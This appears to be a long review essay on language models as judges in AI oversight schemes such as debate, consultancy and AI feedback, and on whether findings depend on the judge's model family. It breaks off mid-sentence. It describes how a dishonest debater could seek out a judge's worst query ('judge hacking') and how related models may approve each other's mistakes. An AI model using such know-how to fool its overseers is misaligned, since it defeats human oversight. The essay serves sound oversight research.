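# Language models as judges in AI oversight: dependence on model family and architecture

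## What the judge does in debate and recursive oversight, and why models replaced people

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot check unaided. It arises because developers train language models (AI systems that learn to produce text from very large collections of text) partly by reward. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer. Developers then train the first model to score well on those predictions. RLHF works only as well as people can tell good answers from bad ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that where people cannot tell, RLHF trains models to sound truthful without making them truthful.

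*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right. But no developer can pay experts to read an entire contract for each training example.

Researchers have proposed several schemes in which AI systems do part of the checking and a weaker judge gives the verdict. The judge was originally a person, but in most recent experiments it is another language model, often a smaller or older one from the same family as the model it judges. The results may therefore depend on the particular judge, on its model family, or on the fact that it is a language model.

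### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game for two AI agents and a human judge. Both agents answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the verdict serves as the reward during training. The agents, which can be two copies of one model, improve by playing against each other. After training, users can take the model's opening answer without holding a debate.

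Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each agent picks the most damaging objection, and the judge only has to settle the last point raised, without ever seeing a full list of each place's merits.

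The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat whether lying is harder in any given setting as an empirical question. They also concede that training a very capable AI to be convincing sounds dangerous, since an agent will learn to lie if its opponent can't expose the lie.

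Their optimism drew on complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover and becomes confident in an answer it could not have computed itself. To make the analogy with debate, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, roughly meaning that its running time stays manageable as questions get longer. A judge who answers the question $q$ alone computes $H(q)$ and can solve only problems in the class P. A judge who checks a solution $x$ proposed by someone else can handle problems of the form $\exists x\, H(q,x)$, the class NP. If an opponent may reply with an objection $y$, the form becomes $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$, meaning that some proposal survives every objection. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question,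 the same judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical number of steps.

For example, suppose Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which determines the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and test whether that number is prime.

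Later researchers kept the idea but changed the format. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one player writes a solution to a mathematics problem and the other criticises it. The judge, also a language model, reads the solution and the criticism but not the private reasoning behind either. It votes eight times. If six votes go to the solver, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

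### Consultancy

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy to test whether the second debater helps. In consultancy, a single expert argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half of the time, and the judge asks questions before deciding. They intended this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person also deals with one source that may know more than they do and may not be honest.

In their experiments, judges answered questions about short science fiction stories they had not read. They saw the question, two possible answers, the experts' arguments and short quotations that the software had confirmed as genuine. They gave a probability for each answer and could ask for another round, which slightly lowered their score. The score was $\log_2 p - 0.05t$, where $p$ is the probability they finally gave to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times they continued. A judge who stopped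 at once scored −1 for a 50/50 guess and 0 for being certain of the right answer. The researchers used the verdicts to measure how often judges reached the truth and did not train any AI system on them.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested judges that answered without help. This comparison matters because consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat. A consultant who must lie half of the time is a poor source, so debate can improve on consultancy and still leave the judge no better off than with no help.

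### Recursive reward modelling and AI feedback

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed another approach, which repeats reward modelling for tasks that the user cannot assess. In ordinary reward modelling, a reward model learns what a user wants from the user's feedback, and an agent then trains to earn reward from that model. In the repeated version, the user trains a first agent on a simple task, that agent helps the user evaluate the work of a second, the second helps with a third, and so on.

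A user training an agent to write fantasy novels cannot read a whole novel for every reward, so previously trained agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. The user is the judge but sees the work partly through their reports, and the user's verdict helps train the next reward model. As the chain of agents gets longer, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation. Leike and colleagues left open whether small mistakes by one agent would lead to larger mistakes in the next.

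Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a model instead of people to make the individual judgments. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) developed it at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI* to train a model to avoid harmful answers. The model being trained writes two responses to a prompt. A judge model is given the prompt, both responses and a written principle, and picks the response that better fits the principle. A preference model is trained on many of these choices and then supplies the reward. Around ten principles replaced human labels for harmfulness, whereas RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels. People still labelled the data on helpfulness.

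Lee, Phatale and colleagues tried a more direct version in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). Their judge model rates each response from 1 to 10 during training. The software averages the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each, and rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1. This number is used directly as the reward, without a preference model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the change from RLHF as replacing the probability that a human prefers one answer with the probability that an AI does. It then matters how well the two agree and how their disagreements affect the model being trained.

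### The case for architecture neutrality

None of these schemes requires anyone to look inside the systems under supervision. A debate protocol fixes what messages the players exchange, in what order, and who gives the verdict. Any system that can produce the messages and learn from reward can play. Irving and colleagues stress that debate does not restrict how developers build the agents. They wanted this because, if a safety method only works on weaker designs, developers who skip it will have the stronger systems. Leike and colleagues similarly thought that most of their approach would work with learning systems other than deep neural networks.

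The formal work supports the same argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a debater as any program that turns the question and the earlier messages into a new message. The honest debater must win with at least a set probability against every possible opponent, even one with unlimited computing time. Such a guarantee covers today's language models and would also cover a system built on principles that nobody has thought of yet. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) treats a language model as a function of the conversation so far and a private state that the person checking its claims never sees.

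In the first debate experiment, Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits and no language model. Two search programs saw the whole image, claimed different digits and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few pixels. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest program chose the six pixels, and the dishonest one had to commit to its false answer in advance, accuracy rose to 88.9%.

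Debate still places some requirements on the debaters. The strongest results of Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely on cross-examination, in which the verifier questions separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. This is easy to arrange for software that can be copied and reset. The debaters must also be able to write out their reasoning in a form that a careful person could have checked, which a very alien system might not be able to do. Irving and colleagues also suggested a variant in which each debater can read the other's internal activations, and that variant does depend on how the debaters work.

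The argument concerns the debaters. The judge is part of the protocol, and the theorems hold only if the judge meets certain conditions.

### What the theory requires of the judge

In the 2018 analogy, the judge is an algorithm that always evaluates the final statement correctly. Irving and colleagues did not think people were this reliable. They suggested that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' capacity would limit debate, and they left open whether people are above it. People may accept a false statement because they already believe it. They may understand any three consecutive statements and still lose track of a debate with a hundred. Some arguments also depend on concepts the judge has never encountered.

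Another weakness of the 2018 result was that the honest debater might need an unmanageable amount of computation to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed this weakness with doubly-efficient debate. They consider a computation of $T$ steps, some of which require human judgement. Their example is a review of research on caffeine and learning, where one step is to judge whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. One debater writes out the whole computation, and the other points to a step it considers wrong. The verifier checks only that step, and asks a human rater if it requires judgement. With cross-examination, the honest debater needs only slightly more time than the computation itself (on the order of $T \log T$), and the number of human judgements stays constant as $T$ grows.

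This design splits the judge into a verifier, which is a simple program that follows the rules, and an oracle, which is a black box that represents the human and that the verifier can consult. In the basic version the oracle cannot be wrong, because the correct answer is defined as whatever the full computation would produce using the oracle's replies. Zhang and colleagues note that formal work on debate generally treats human judgements as defining what is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a real oracle is likely to be flawed, and they list as an open problem whether their results could still hold if it answered some queries wrongly. More recent theory has looked at other limitations, such as arguments whose flaws are too well hidden for an honest opponent to find. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the second debater, but its protocols still verify computations that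 consult an oracle.

If a developer uses a language model as the oracle, the proofs still hold, since they work for any oracle. But the debate then identifies the answer that one would reach by consulting that model at enormous length. To conclude that this answer reflects human judgement, one must also assume that the model replies as people would.

The theorem for noisy judgement shows roughly how strong that premise has to be. It applies to computations that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call $K$-Lipschitz. If one oracle replaces another, the probability that such a computation ends in "yes" changes by less than $K$ times the largest difference between the two oracles on any single query. With $K = 2$, if a model's replies never differ from those of human raters by more than 5 percentage points, the final probability changes by less than 10 points. If the model is 25 points off on one type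 of query, the final probability could change by almost 50 points, even if the model matches people perfectly on all other queries. Good average agreement is not enough, because the bound depends on the worst query. Debaters choose which step the judge sees, so a dishonest debater has an incentive to look for that query.

Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude that a model can check another model's claims in their protocol only if its chance of passing a false claim stays below a known bound, whatever the other model does. For a language model, evidence of such a bound would have to come largely from testing, and a test covers only one version of one model with one set of instructions. So a property that theorists could assume the judge had becomes, in an experiment, an empirical claim about the particular model judging, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

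### Why researchers turned to model judges

The most obvious reason models replaced people as judges is that they are faster and less expensive. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them student debaters, and took from February to August 2023 to collect 413 debates and consultancies. Kenton and colleagues, using model judges in 2024, made roughly five million calls to language models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of judge and analysed 507 human decisions and more than 75,000 model decisions. For preference labels, Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human annotation. Training needs even more verdicts than evaluation, because every attempt by the model being trained requires at least one.

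Human judging was a concern from the start, and Irving and colleagues suggested that a model could learn to predict human verdicts and judge most debates itself. They expected that this model could be less capable than the debaters, since judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. Developers could check the model by showing the same debates to people and comparing their verdicts with its predictions.

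Using models as judges also saves time. With human feedback, a developer who changes the goal of training has to collect new labels, whereas Bai and colleagues could revise a principle and run the judge again. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues gave faster iteration and lower cost as their two reasons for using models in place of people.

Model judges also make experiments easier to repeat. People learn, get tired and remember what they have read. Michael and colleagues allowed each participant to judge only one question per story, and their pool of debaters changed over the months. Carro and colleagues showed each human participant a single debate, to keep one debate from influencing the next verdict. A model whose weights stay fixed can judge the same debate under every condition, and again with the arguments in reverse order. (It still has a random element, which is one reason to average several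 votes.)

Finally, model judges let researchers choose how much weaker the judge should be. In 2018 most AI systems were less capable than people, so Irving and colleagues proposed imitating a superhuman debater by giving the debater information that the judge lacked. This is why the judges in New York could not read the stories. Six years later, Kenton and colleagues had Gemini Pro 1.5 debate before four model judges, ranging from the small open model Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. But a weak model may not be weak in the same way as a person judging a superhuman AI. A small model may have been trained on far more text than any human judge has read, yet reason much worse. That text may even include the test material. Michael and colleagues warned that their public-domain stories were probably in training data.

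### Stand-in or permanent overseer

Some researchers treat a model judge as a temporary stand-in for a person, as Kenton and colleagues did in 2024, when they also suggested studies with human judges for comparison. Others expect models to keep the role permanently. Bai and colleagues wanted AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, and their judge model supplied the training signal. By 2026, several researchers from the 2024 study were describing oversight of each new model by its predecessor as a natural way for AI development to proceed, and Kenton and colleagues designed their training experiment to imitate this process. Ordinary practice has also moved toward lasting use of AI feedback. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it began as a cheaper source of preference labels and has since spread to evaluation, and to rewards based on written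 rubrics for tasks without checkable answers.

The two aims require different evidence. A model standing in for human judges should give the verdicts people would give, including the wrong ones. If it rejects a misleading argument that would fool most people, the experiment makes human-judged debate look safer than it is. A permanent overseer needs to be right, whether or not it judges as people do, and to stay right while training pushes the other model to find and exploit its errors. Researchers call this exploitation judge hacking.

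The judge's role also determines whether sharing a model family with the debaters is a problem. Suppose a Gemini model judges a debate between two other Gemini models. If the judge stands in for a person, the shared family is a flaw in the experiment, because no human judge shares the debaters' training. If the developer intends to have last year's model supervise this year's, the shared family is part of what needs testing, and an unrelated judge would make the experiment less realistic.

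### Three levels of dependence

A finding depends on one model if it would change with a different judge. For example, in one of Carro and colleagues' settings, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to about 79% (a drop that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance).

Dependence on a model family means that a finding holds for judges from one developer's line of models and fails for others, or holds only when judge and debater are related. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a debate training experiment in which the debater and the judge both started as versions of Claude 2. In one test by Lee and colleagues, the judge and the model being trained started as the same model. If related models share a blind spot, such a judge will tend to approve mistakes it would have made itself.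 The result from Carro and colleagues could also be an instance of this. Their debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, so the judge that got worse was also related to them, and a single comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

The broadest dependence is on the paradigm, the general way of building AI. Today that means training neural networks on large amounts of text and then fine-tuning them. Carro and colleagues tested eight judge models from five developers, all built this way. If such models tend to accept some kind of bad argument because of how they learn, all eight judges could make the same mistake, and adding a ninth of the same kind from another developer would not reveal it. Experimenters would need a different kind of judge, most obviously people. The digit-reading network of 2018 was arguably another kind, though it could judge only digits.

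## Two studies of debates judged by weaker models

Most early experiments with debating language models, including the one by Michael and colleagues, hid a story from the judge, so debate could help just by supplying quotations from it. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether a weaker model could also judge stronger ones when all the models had the same information and the stronger ones only reasoned better. One of their judges came from another developer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reported larger gains, but every judge in that study belonged to the same model family as the debaters it judged.

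### Four judges for one pair of debaters

Kenton and colleagues turned nine existing tests into questions with two possible answers and drew 128 questions from each. In three, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. In five others, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions and graduate-level science, judge and debaters saw the same text. The ninth test used questions with images.

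Two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 debated for three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per turn. The four judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. Only GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, came from outside Google. Each judge also answered the questions alone and judged consultancies.

Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks. On the tests with a hidden article it also beat answering alone, for every judge except Gemma 7B. The five text tests with nothing hidden are the ones that matter most for oversight, and there the results differed from judge to judge:

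- Gemma 7B was more accurate alone than after reading a debate.
- GPT-3.5 was more accurate with the debate (p = 0.037, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance less than 4% of the time if debate had no effect).
- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no statistically significant difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemini Pro 1.5, judging copies of itself, was less accurate with the debate than without it.

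Kenton and colleagues thought that Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini Pro 1.5 was as capable as the debaters, so its result has little bearing on supervising stronger systems. The other two models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, were roughly equal as judges. Only Gemini Pro 1.0 was related to the debaters, so comparing these two is the closest the study comes to testing whether family matters.

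This comparison is a weak test of whether model family matters. GPT-3.5's gain would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons (here four, giving 1.25%). The gap between p = 0.037 and p = 0.1 is also too small to show that the two judges differed. An unrelated judge could evidently follow Gemini's arguments well enough to do no worse than it did alone. But because the two judges also differ in training data, size and age, comparing them could only have revealed a very large effect of family.

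The loss of accuracy when Gemini Pro 1.5 judged itself is more surprising, since a capable judge could have ignored the debate and given its own answer. Kenton and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning was the cause. Benchmarks and users' requests mostly consist of direct questions, so models are trained heavily on answering questions and very little on weighing two opposed arguments. If this is right, the disappointing results partly reflect a weakness of current language models in general. Another developer's model would probably share it, whereas a person might not. Kenton and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning the judges on debates might remove it.

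They also read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had misjudged. Of the 12 on formal logic, 11 went wrong because the judge itself made a logical error. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use the point. A shared blind spot can't explain those cases, because the judge and debater were the same model and it had found the flaw when debating. The 12 debates on common misconceptions failed for more varied reasons, and in half of them the question was ambiguous.

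### Low ratings for GPT-3.5

In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues varied the debaters. Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and two versions of Gemini Pro 1.5 argued against each other in one-turn debates, and each received an Elo rating, the kind used in chess. Under their formula, debater $i$ should beat debater $j$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_j-E_i)/500}},$$

where $E_i$ and $E_j$ are the two ratings. A debater rated 500 points above its opponent should therefore win ten debates out of eleven.

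Gemini Pro 1.5 judged these debates, and Gemini Pro 1.0 judged them in a second analysis. Both gave GPT-3.5 a lower rating than its general capabilities would suggest. Kenton and colleagues speculated that this was because the judges favoured arguments from models in their own family. Gemini Pro 1.0 also rated Gemma 7B, another Google model, relatively highly.

The evidence is thin. GPT-3.5 may have been worse at arguing than at other tasks, and Gemini Pro 1.0 may have been easier for a weak debater to convince. Having a GPT model judge the same debates would help separate these explanations, but no GPT model judged them.

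Panickssery, Sudhir and Kaunismaa (2024) did use judges from two families in a small replication, *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems*. They generated 100 wrong answers to school mathematics questions, with matching false proofs. Seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta debated, and two GPT models and two of Meta's Llama models judged. The main result was similar to Google DeepMind's. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat a judge working alone.

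Some models ranked higher with judges from their own family. Llama 2 13B came first and third out of seven with the two Llama judges, but fifth and sixth with the GPT judges. GPT-3.5 came first with both GPT judges, and fourth and second with the Llama judges. But Llama 3 8B came third with both GPT judges, and only fifth and sixth with the Llama judges. GPT-4o came no higher than fifth with any judge, including itself. The judges may have had some preference for their own family, but other factors clearly affected the ratings too. Measuring that preference properly requires controlling for the quality of the arguments.

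### Five pairings, each from one developer

In the main Google DeepMind experiment, the researchers assigned each debater an answer, so one debater always had to defend a wrong one. Elasky and colleagues changed this format in their 2026 study. A proposer wrote its own solution to a problem, and a critic (another copy of the same model) decided whether to agree with it. The two then discussed the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct.

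The study mainly compared the protocol with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic. This is a fairer baseline than a consultant who must lie half the time. A reader objected that, without opposed debaters, the protocol is closer to a grader with some assistance than to debate. The results do provide more evidence about the value of an independent critic than about the zero-sum game proposed in 2018.

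The researchers used 976 programming problems, whose solutions they could check with hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle requires inferring a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and producing the exact grid that the rule gives for a new case. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution.

| Debater → judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge did its own checking (consultancy, debate) |
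|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The models in each pairing come from the same developer: Alibaba (Qwen), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude) or OpenAI (gpt-oss). Debate helped in the first three pairings but made no detectable difference in the last two, although the study could have missed a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points.

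The gains are in points of macro-F1, on a scale from 0 to 100. To calculate it, one first takes the verdict "correct" and finds the judge's precision $P$ (the share of its "correct" verdicts that are right) and its recall $R$ (the share of correct solutions that it recognises). These combine into

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect", which penalises a judge that approves everything. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that always returns "correct" has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 37.8, because its F1 score for "incorrect" is zero.

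Consultancy tends to make judges more agreeable, which affects some measures more than others. The reader who doubted that this was really debate also pointed out that macro-F1 favours judges with balanced verdicts, so debate could look better even if the judge had learned nothing from it. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy figures. Debate raised accuracy by 7.6 points for the large Qwen pairing, 10.8 for Gemini and 10.9 for Claude, and by 1.3 points or less for the other two pairings. These gains are smaller than the gains in macro-F1, but the same three pairings benefit.

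Most of the improvement came from the critic's first message, and further rounds added almost nothing. In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often with debate than with consultancy. Approving wrong solutions is the most harmful error in training because it rewards a model for being wrong.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues identified two conditions that distinguished the successful pairings. The first is that the critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. A critic can fail this condition even if it is better than the judge at solving the problems. For example, gpt-oss-120B solved more programming problems than gpt-oss-20B, but as a critic it was slightly worse at classifying solutions than the smaller model was as a judge. In the weaker Qwen pairing, the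 critic's advantage was less than one point.

The second condition is that the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. One programming problem asks for a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number $s$. The smallest total is $2n-1$, but the proposer's program accepted any total of at least $n$. When the Qwen3.5-35B judge saw only the solution, it worked through the examples in the problem statement, found nothing wrong and approved it. When a critic pointed out the minimum, the judge rederived it and tested its own case of three nodes and a total of 3. The minimum for three nodes is 5, so the judge correctly rejected the program.

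Another program gave the wrong output for an input of zero, and the critic identified this exact case. The gpt-oss-20B judge wrote a table in which the program had a special rule for zero, although the program contained no such rule, and dismissed the objection with 99% confidence.

The last column of the table above shows how often the judges did their own checking when they reached a correct verdict. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and to 16% when the judge read only the critic's opening. The critic's presence seems to have made this judge do less of its own checking.

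The reviewer that labelled the transcripts was also a language model, Claude Opus, and no human checked its labels. If it favoured models from its own family, that could have helped the Claude judge reach 100%. But such a preference wouldn't explain why the Qwen3.5-35B judge scored almost as high, or why the rate for gpt-oss-20B fell so sharply between two formats that the same reviewer labelled.

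Another experiment supports the first condition. In the debates between copies of Qwen3.5-122B, Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B itself. The score with debate barely changed, from 83.3 to 83.7, while the score with consultancy rose from 69.2 to 80.5. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge could already find most of the errors that the critic would have pointed out.

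The second condition is less secure. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an updated account of the work, compares cases where the critic was right with cases where it was wrong. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this gap is expected, because critics are more often wrong on hard problems. Even so, the researchers concluded that in many cases the judges were probably just approving whatever the critic said, despite instructions to check for themselves.

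This is hard to reconcile with a checking rate of 98%. Perhaps a judge can work through the critic's argument and still make the same mistake. Similarly, in the puzzle transcripts, judges who approved a wrong solution had nearly always tested it against the proposer's rule without checking whether the rule fitted the examples.

The updated account also added mathematics problems, on which the gpt-oss pairing did benefit from debate, scoring 74.6 against 68.2 for consultancy. So the failure on code was not a fixed trait of the gpt-oss family. But the same judge scored 75.0 when it saw only the solution, with no defence or critic. The consultant's defence had misled the judge on these problems, and adding a critic did little more than correct for that.

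### One prompt, opposite effects

The original instructions told the judge to work through an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased, reject a solution only if it found a specific failing input, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt. Elasky and colleagues noticed that the Qwen3.5-35B judge sometimes invented bugs in correct programs, apparently from searching so hard for a failing input. They removed these instructions and reran the judge on the same transcripts.

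With the simpler prompt, Qwen3.5-35B's score rose by 8.2 points in consultancy and 1.4 in debate. This cut the advantage of debate from 14.0 points to 7.3. The researchers treat the smaller figure as the more reliable estimate for this pairing. They did not repeat the test on the puzzles, so the Gemini and Claude gains may depend on the prompt too.

The same change had the opposite effect on gpt-oss-20B, whose scores fell in all four formats, by between 2.4 and 6.9 points. Formatting problems caused part of the fall. Software could read more than 99% of this judge's verdicts under the original prompt, but only 87% of its debate verdicts under the simpler one. The longer instructions had apparently helped the model format its answers correctly.

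Elasky and colleagues say that a judge's response to the prompt depends on its family. That may be too strong, since they tested only one gpt-oss judge. The larger Qwen judge also hardly reacted to the change, with no score moving by more than 1.5 points, so the effect could depend on the particular model rather than the family. Either way, when judges from different developers receive the same prompt, some of the difference between them will come from how well it suits each one.

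### What related pairings can establish

The 2026 results are evidence that debate can help a judge from the same family as the debaters, and that this is not limited to one developer's models, since it happened with Qwen, Gemini and Claude. Having Claude Opus 4.5 judge Claude Opus 4.6 also closely resembles a developer using each model to supervise its successor.

These results can't show how much the family relationship contributed, because the judge was related to the debaters in every pairing. The gain of 15.7 points for Claude might have been 5 or 25 points with a Gemini judge. Comparing the families with one another doesn't help either, because the Gemini and Claude models worked only on puzzles, the Qwen and gpt-oss models worked only on code, and the judges varied a great deal in ability.

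The appendices cover the stronger Qwen judge, the simpler prompts and a test with two consultants, but each judge still belongs to the same family as its debaters. The 2024 experiment with GPT-3.5 is therefore the only case in the two studies where a judge from one developer assessed debates between another developer's models.

Neither condition is defined in terms of model family, so one could assess both for an unrelated model or a person by measuring how well that judge classifies solutions alone and how often it checks the critic's claims. This makes the conditions better candidates for a general finding than the size of any particular gain. But neither condition was met in the two unsuccessful pairings, so the study can't show whether failing only one would have prevented a benefit. Elasky and colleagues call the first condition a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings.

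### Do relatives make better or worse judges?

A reader of the updated account suggested two ways model family might matter. Related models may interpret each other's reasoning better, which would help the judge follow a sound criticism. They may also fail in the same ways, in which case the critic would miss the errors that the judge misses.

Some evidence for the first idea comes from experiments in which one model continues or uses another's written reasoning. In *CoT-X* (2025), reasoning passed between models of the same family was consistently more useful than reasoning passed between families. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) describes many successful transfers between different models, so a shared family is hardly necessary. In some of those transfers, though, the receiving model may have picked the answer out of the text rather than understood the reasoning, and a judge that did this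 would be copying the debater.

The results in *Reasoning Relay* (Lu, Kim and colleagues, 2025) are more ambiguous than its conclusion that models continue reasoning more smoothly within a family. The researchers cut off solutions to mathematics problems partway through and had a smaller model finish them. Wherever they made the cut, Llama 3.1 8B finished Gemma's solutions more accurately than the small Gemma model did. It also finished Llama's solutions more accurately, probably because it is better at mathematics. When the cut came early, its lead was smaller on Gemma's solutions (1.8 points) than on Llama's (6.0 points), which could be a sign of family compatibility. This difference disappeared when the cut came late.

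Even if related models follow each other's arguments more easily, they would not necessarily be better judges, because misleading arguments may also be easier for them to follow.

The evidence for shared failures is stronger, though it comes from checking answers rather than from debate. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had language models check solutions written by themselves, by other models in the same family and by models from other families, using 37 models and nine tests. They measured how much a checker helps as the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. If 60% of a model's solutions are correct, and 75% of the accepted ones are, the gain is 15 percentage points.

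Checkers generally helped most with solutions from other families and least with their own. The better a model was at solving problems, the more likely it was to accept wrong solutions from itself or its relatives. Lu and colleagues also found that the more similar the text of two models' solutions was, the more often one model accepted the other's mistakes. This held between families as well as within them, so a judge from another developer may offer little protection if it reasons similarly.

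Their definition of a family is narrower than usual. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 count as separate families, and so do the versions of a model before and after fine-tuning. Some of the "cross-family" pairs are therefore related, which probably makes the difference look smaller than it is. Another possible reason models gain so little from checking their own work is that the strongest ones already do it while solving the problem. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions.

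The 2026 debate study partly tests the same idea, because each critic was a copy of the model that had written the solution. Elasky and colleagues' figures for critics' verdicts imply that critics caught between 47% of wrong solutions (gpt-oss-120B) and 78% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), which suggests that copies do not share every blind spot. When critics did approve a wrong solution, they had usually accepted the proposer's framing of the problem. An unrelated critic might have questioned that framing or might have accepted it too.

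Whether shared errors matter also depends on how the judge uses the criticism. Suppose a judge working alone assesses 75 of 100 solutions correctly and the critic assesses 85 correctly. If the two models are closely related, the critic's 15 mistakes may all be ones the judge would also make. The critic can then correct 10 of the judge's errors, so the judge can reach at most 85. If their mistakes are independent, the critic is correct on roughly 21 of the 25 solutions the judge gets wrong, so a judge that accepted the critic's answer only when it was correct could reach about 96. To do so, it would also have to reject the critic's answer in about 11 cases where its own first answer was right. A judge that always copies the critic gets 85 in both cases.

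In the three successful pairings, the judges' scores were within 3 points of the critics' own, which is what we would see if the judges copied the critics. A judge that copies its critic would gain from an unrelated critic only if that critic were more accurate, because a judge has to tell good criticism from bad to benefit from a critic with different blind spots.

Elasky and colleagues said they expected shared failures to matter more than easier understanding, and that they planned to test pairings across families. The experiment would not be difficult, because they had already shown that one can replace the judge and keep the same transcripts. They also estimated that reproducing all 976 debates between the larger Qwen models would cost $58. The new judge would need a suitable prompt and about the same ability as the old one to classify solutions alone. Changing the critic's family instead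 would test whether an unrelated model finds errors that a copy of the proposer misses.

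## Do model judges favour their own family?

Kenton and colleagues suspected that Gemini judges underrated GPT-3.5 because it came from another developer, but GPT-3.5 may have argued badly. Anyone measuring favouritism in judges has to separate bias from real differences in quality. If a Qwen judge gives its highest marks to Qwen's answers, it may be biased, or those answers may be the best.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which comparing two judges only with each other wrongly suggests that one favours itself. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B answered the same requests, and each then judged which answer was better. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 52.3% of the wins, and the Llama judge gave them 50.0%. A panel of three other models gave them 54.5%, so the Qwen judge, if anything, slightly underrated its own answers.

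### Separating preference from quality

Chen and colleagues turned this comparison into a measure called the DBG score (the difference between the biased judge and a "gold" judge). Suppose the judge's own answer is better than its rival by an amount $\delta$, and the judge adds a bias $b$ in its own favour. The score is

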